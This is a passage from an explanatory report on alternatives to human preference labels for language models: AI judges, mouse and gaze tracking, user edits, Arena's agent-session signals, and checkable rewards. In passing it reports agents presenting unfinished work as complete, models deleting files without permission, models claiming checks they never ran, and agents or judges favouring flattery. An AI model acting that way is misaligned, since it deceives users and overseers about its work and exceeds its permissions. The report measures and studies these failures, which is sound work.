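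Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every comparison of these answers, with no human judges. The researchers instructed it to favor concise answers and to rank the answers as most people would. They didn't use a GPT model as the judge because GPT-4o had supplied the labels. This reduces the risk of self-preference, but Claude and GPT-4o could still share biases that people don't have.

The researchers also collected no new human labels for the experiment. When the method needed a human label, they looked it up in the existing dataset, after the reversals. Those reversals had removed the human choices that a reward model was worst at reproducing, which probably made RLTHF's task easier. This also helps explain why RLTHF's accuracy on HH-RLHF was so much higher than that of the reward model Sharma and colleagues cited. Real annotators would see unusually difficult pairs, because active selection picks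 them out, and these can take longer to label and lead to more errors.

### Mouse movements and gaze

A company can try to infer people's preferences from how they read instead of asking a model to predict them. In June 2026, Chang and colleagues tested this with 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They kept data from 59 after removing those whose gaze recordings or written summaries were poor.

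Each worker picked a topic, such as a person or event they had heard of but didn't know well, and asked chatbots at least three questions about it. In the 695 pairwise tasks, two answers appeared side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. Workers had to say which answer they preferred before asking another question.

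The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to guess each choice from features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far they read. Workers tended to read further into the answers they preferred.

| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Text features and gaze | 61% |
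| Text features and mouse | 63% |
| Text features, mouse and gaze | 64% |

Mouse data alone was nearly as informative as mouse and webcam gaze data together, partly because people had to move the cursor into the text box to scroll through a long answer. When answers were short, they could leave the cursor anywhere, and gaze data became more useful.

The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers used all the data to choose the 50 most useful features, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

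Even at 64% accuracy, these predictions are weak labels. If their errors were random, they would correspond to an attentiveness of 0.28, and about 13 of them would provide as much information as one careful choice. That might be acceptable to a company that can record millions of reading sessions but receives very few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Systematic errors would be worse. For example, a person may linger on an answer because it is confusing, and a model that learned from lingering could become more confusing.

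Chang and colleagues also trained eight small models on the predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it made the predictions slightly more accurate. Training on the workers' own choices raised the score by only 0.11. However, the training method gave more weight to confident predictions, and the workers' choices had no confidence levels, so the results don't show that mouse data are more informative than stated choices.

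The study was small, and 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. It also resembled a laboratory experiment. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and knew they would have to pick an answer, so they read to judge. Outside the study, someone who wants a recipe may stop reading once they find the oven temperature, and stopping early would look like dislike.

The method still needs explicit feedback, because the random forest learned to interpret reading behaviour from the workers' stated choices. Developers also need new recordings to judge new responses. The workers consented and the researchers recorded no video, but the researchers warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without permission.

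### Edits, follow-up messages and copying

Other kinds of user behaviour are easier to interpret. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work that improved language models using people's edits, later replies in a conversation, clicks and copying.

An edit is very close to a preference label. If a person changes a drafted email before sending it, the developer can treat the edited version as the preferred one and the draft as the rejected one. The pair also shows what the person changed. But people edit for reasons the model couldn't have known, such as a meeting that moved to Thursday, and a model trained on such edits may learn to invent details.

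A follow-up message can be explicit or implicit feedback. "This is broken" is explicit, because the user deliberately states a judgment, even though nobody asked for one. "Make it shorter" is implicit, because the developer has to infer whether the first answer was too long or the user now needs a second version for another purpose. Copying is even more ambiguous, since people copy text to use it, to check it elsewhere, or to show someone a bad answer. None of these actions interrupts the user, but like the hearts in Meta's chatbot, each is much more common in some kinds of conversation than in others.

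### Why long agent tasks strain comparison

A person can compare two poems in a minute, but an AI agent can work for an hour and leave behind dozens of files. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.2, takes an hour and costs $33.11 on the median task, while the second-ranked model, Claude Opus 5.5, takes 26 minutes and costs $8.60. Running both on one typical task would therefore cost about $42 before anyone compared the results. If an engineer paid $110 an hour spent half an hour inspecting each of the two results, the preference label would cost another $110.

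People also steer agents during a task. Arena found that users usually start by handing over a whole job, and that after the first response they take back control far more often than they give up more. A person comparing two agents would have to supervise both, and after the person had corrected each one differently a few times, the agents would no longer be doing the same task.

A patient judge can still miss important details in a long agent session. Sessions in Arena's Agent Mode averaged about 16 tool calls in one week, and coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each. Arena found that agents sometimes presented unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who reads only the final message could prefer the agent that bluffed. Even if the user chooses correctly, the label doesn't show which step went wrong.

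### What Arena measures instead

When Arena launched its agent leaderboard in June 2026, it dropped pairwise votes there. A user works with one agent, whose main model Arena picks at random, and Arena measures how the session goes. The first version combined five signals:

| Signal | What Arena counts |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task |
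| Praise or complaint | Whether messages such as "looks great" outnumber those such as "this is broken" |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Recovery from errors | How many further commands the agent needs after one fails |
| Invented tools | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist |

Of Arena's five signals, the first two are explicit feedback and the last two require no human judgment. Arena also records other behaviour, including more than 50,000 downloads in one week, but downloads were not one of the five. Arena revised the signals in November, and the *Coding Index* now lists task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and reliability with commands.

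For each signal, Arena estimates how much better sessions go with a given model than with the average model:

$$\text{effect}_m = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{model } m] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{model } k].$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome of a session and $M$ is the number of models. If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Arena then averages the effects across signals. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair because a model gets harder tasks only by chance. Recent sessions count more because the mix of models changes.

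Luck matters more here than in a side-by-side vote, where both models face the same prompt. Arena needs about 4,000 rated sessions with each model to have a 50% chance of distinguishing a 72% success rate from a 70% one. The *Coding Index* of November 22 used 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models, an average of about 15,000 per model, though many sessions may lack some of the signals.

However, random assignment doesn't make the users who click comparable across agents. A cheerful agent might persuade more of its satisfied users to press "approve", just as a friendlier chatbot can collect more thumbs-up without being more useful. Agent Mode has replaced the choice between two responses with something closer to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, and it has the same weaknesses. The ranking of models can also depend on which signal is used. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the *Coding Index* by 107 points,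 but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is narrowly ahead on task completion.

The Alignment Index, a leaderboard that Arena released with its October funding announcement, compares how 27 models behaved across 90,000 real agent sessions. According to Arena, newer generations of models do better, but even leading ones have deleted files without permission and reported checks that they never ran. Votes would be a poor way to find such failures, because users who don't know that a check was skipped have no reason to object. Models are hard to rank on rare failures by any method. If the sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300, and a failure that occurred in 1% of them would appear about 33 times, but chance alone could make that count anything from about 22 to 44.

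Arena still ranks chat models by human votes, which it also uses to train and check its automatic rankings. Since July 2026, it has published AutoEval scores for new models. A reward model trained on human preferences replaces the voters, which produces a ranking in under an hour instead of days. Arena labels these scores and updates them once enough people have voted. The update matters because a reward model trained on old votes can't reliably predict how people will react to a style they haven't seen before.

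### Rewards that need no preference

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. A test suite runs code and reports whether it passed, and a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. A developer can use the result as the reward in reinforcement learning, without preference labels or a reward model.

Such rewards are only as good as the check. A fuller set of tests might have prevented the problems that Wen and colleagues saw in their programs, but somebody still has to decide what a program should do and which failures matter. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the theorem somebody wanted.

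Arena has tried having an AI agent open and use an application before judging it, a method it calls Interaction-as-a-Judge, which falls between automatic tests and human judgment. Training a model with these judgments as the only reward improved it by 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of battles against its earlier version.

Many qualities have no such check. To improve image-generation models, Arena combined written criteria with a reward trained on 5 million pairwise votes. The criteria can specify that a picture should contain three goldfish, and the votes indicate which picture people like.

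### What the substitutes are checked against

Nearly every substitute described here depends on explicit human choices at some point, either to train it or to find out whether it works.

| Substitute | What its developers checked it against |
|---|---|
| AI labels for hostile comments | 1,200 comments labelled by three to six people each |
| RLTHF | Existing human choices, some of them reversed, and then an AI judge |
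| Mouse and gaze | The same workers' stated choices |
| AutoEval | Votes that arrive later |
| Interaction-as-a-Judge | Arena scores, among other measures |

Checking an AI judge takes far fewer human choices than training a model on them. To estimate the judge's agreement with people to within 3 percentage points, when the true rate is about 80%, a developer needs roughly 700 human labels. At $1 to $10 each, these cost $700 to $7,000, and the judge can then label millions of pairs. The sample has to resemble the pairs the judge will label. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels matched about 75% of the corrected labels in HH-RLHF, but that figure would have been a poor guide to the comparisons in the mouse study, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 did barely better than chance. Developers also need new human labels when the models change, because a judge that was reliable on older models' answers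 may miss the mistakes newer models make.

An AI judge can agree closely with people and still judge badly. One that perfectly predicted Arena's votes would also reward answers that repeat a user's mistaken beliefs.
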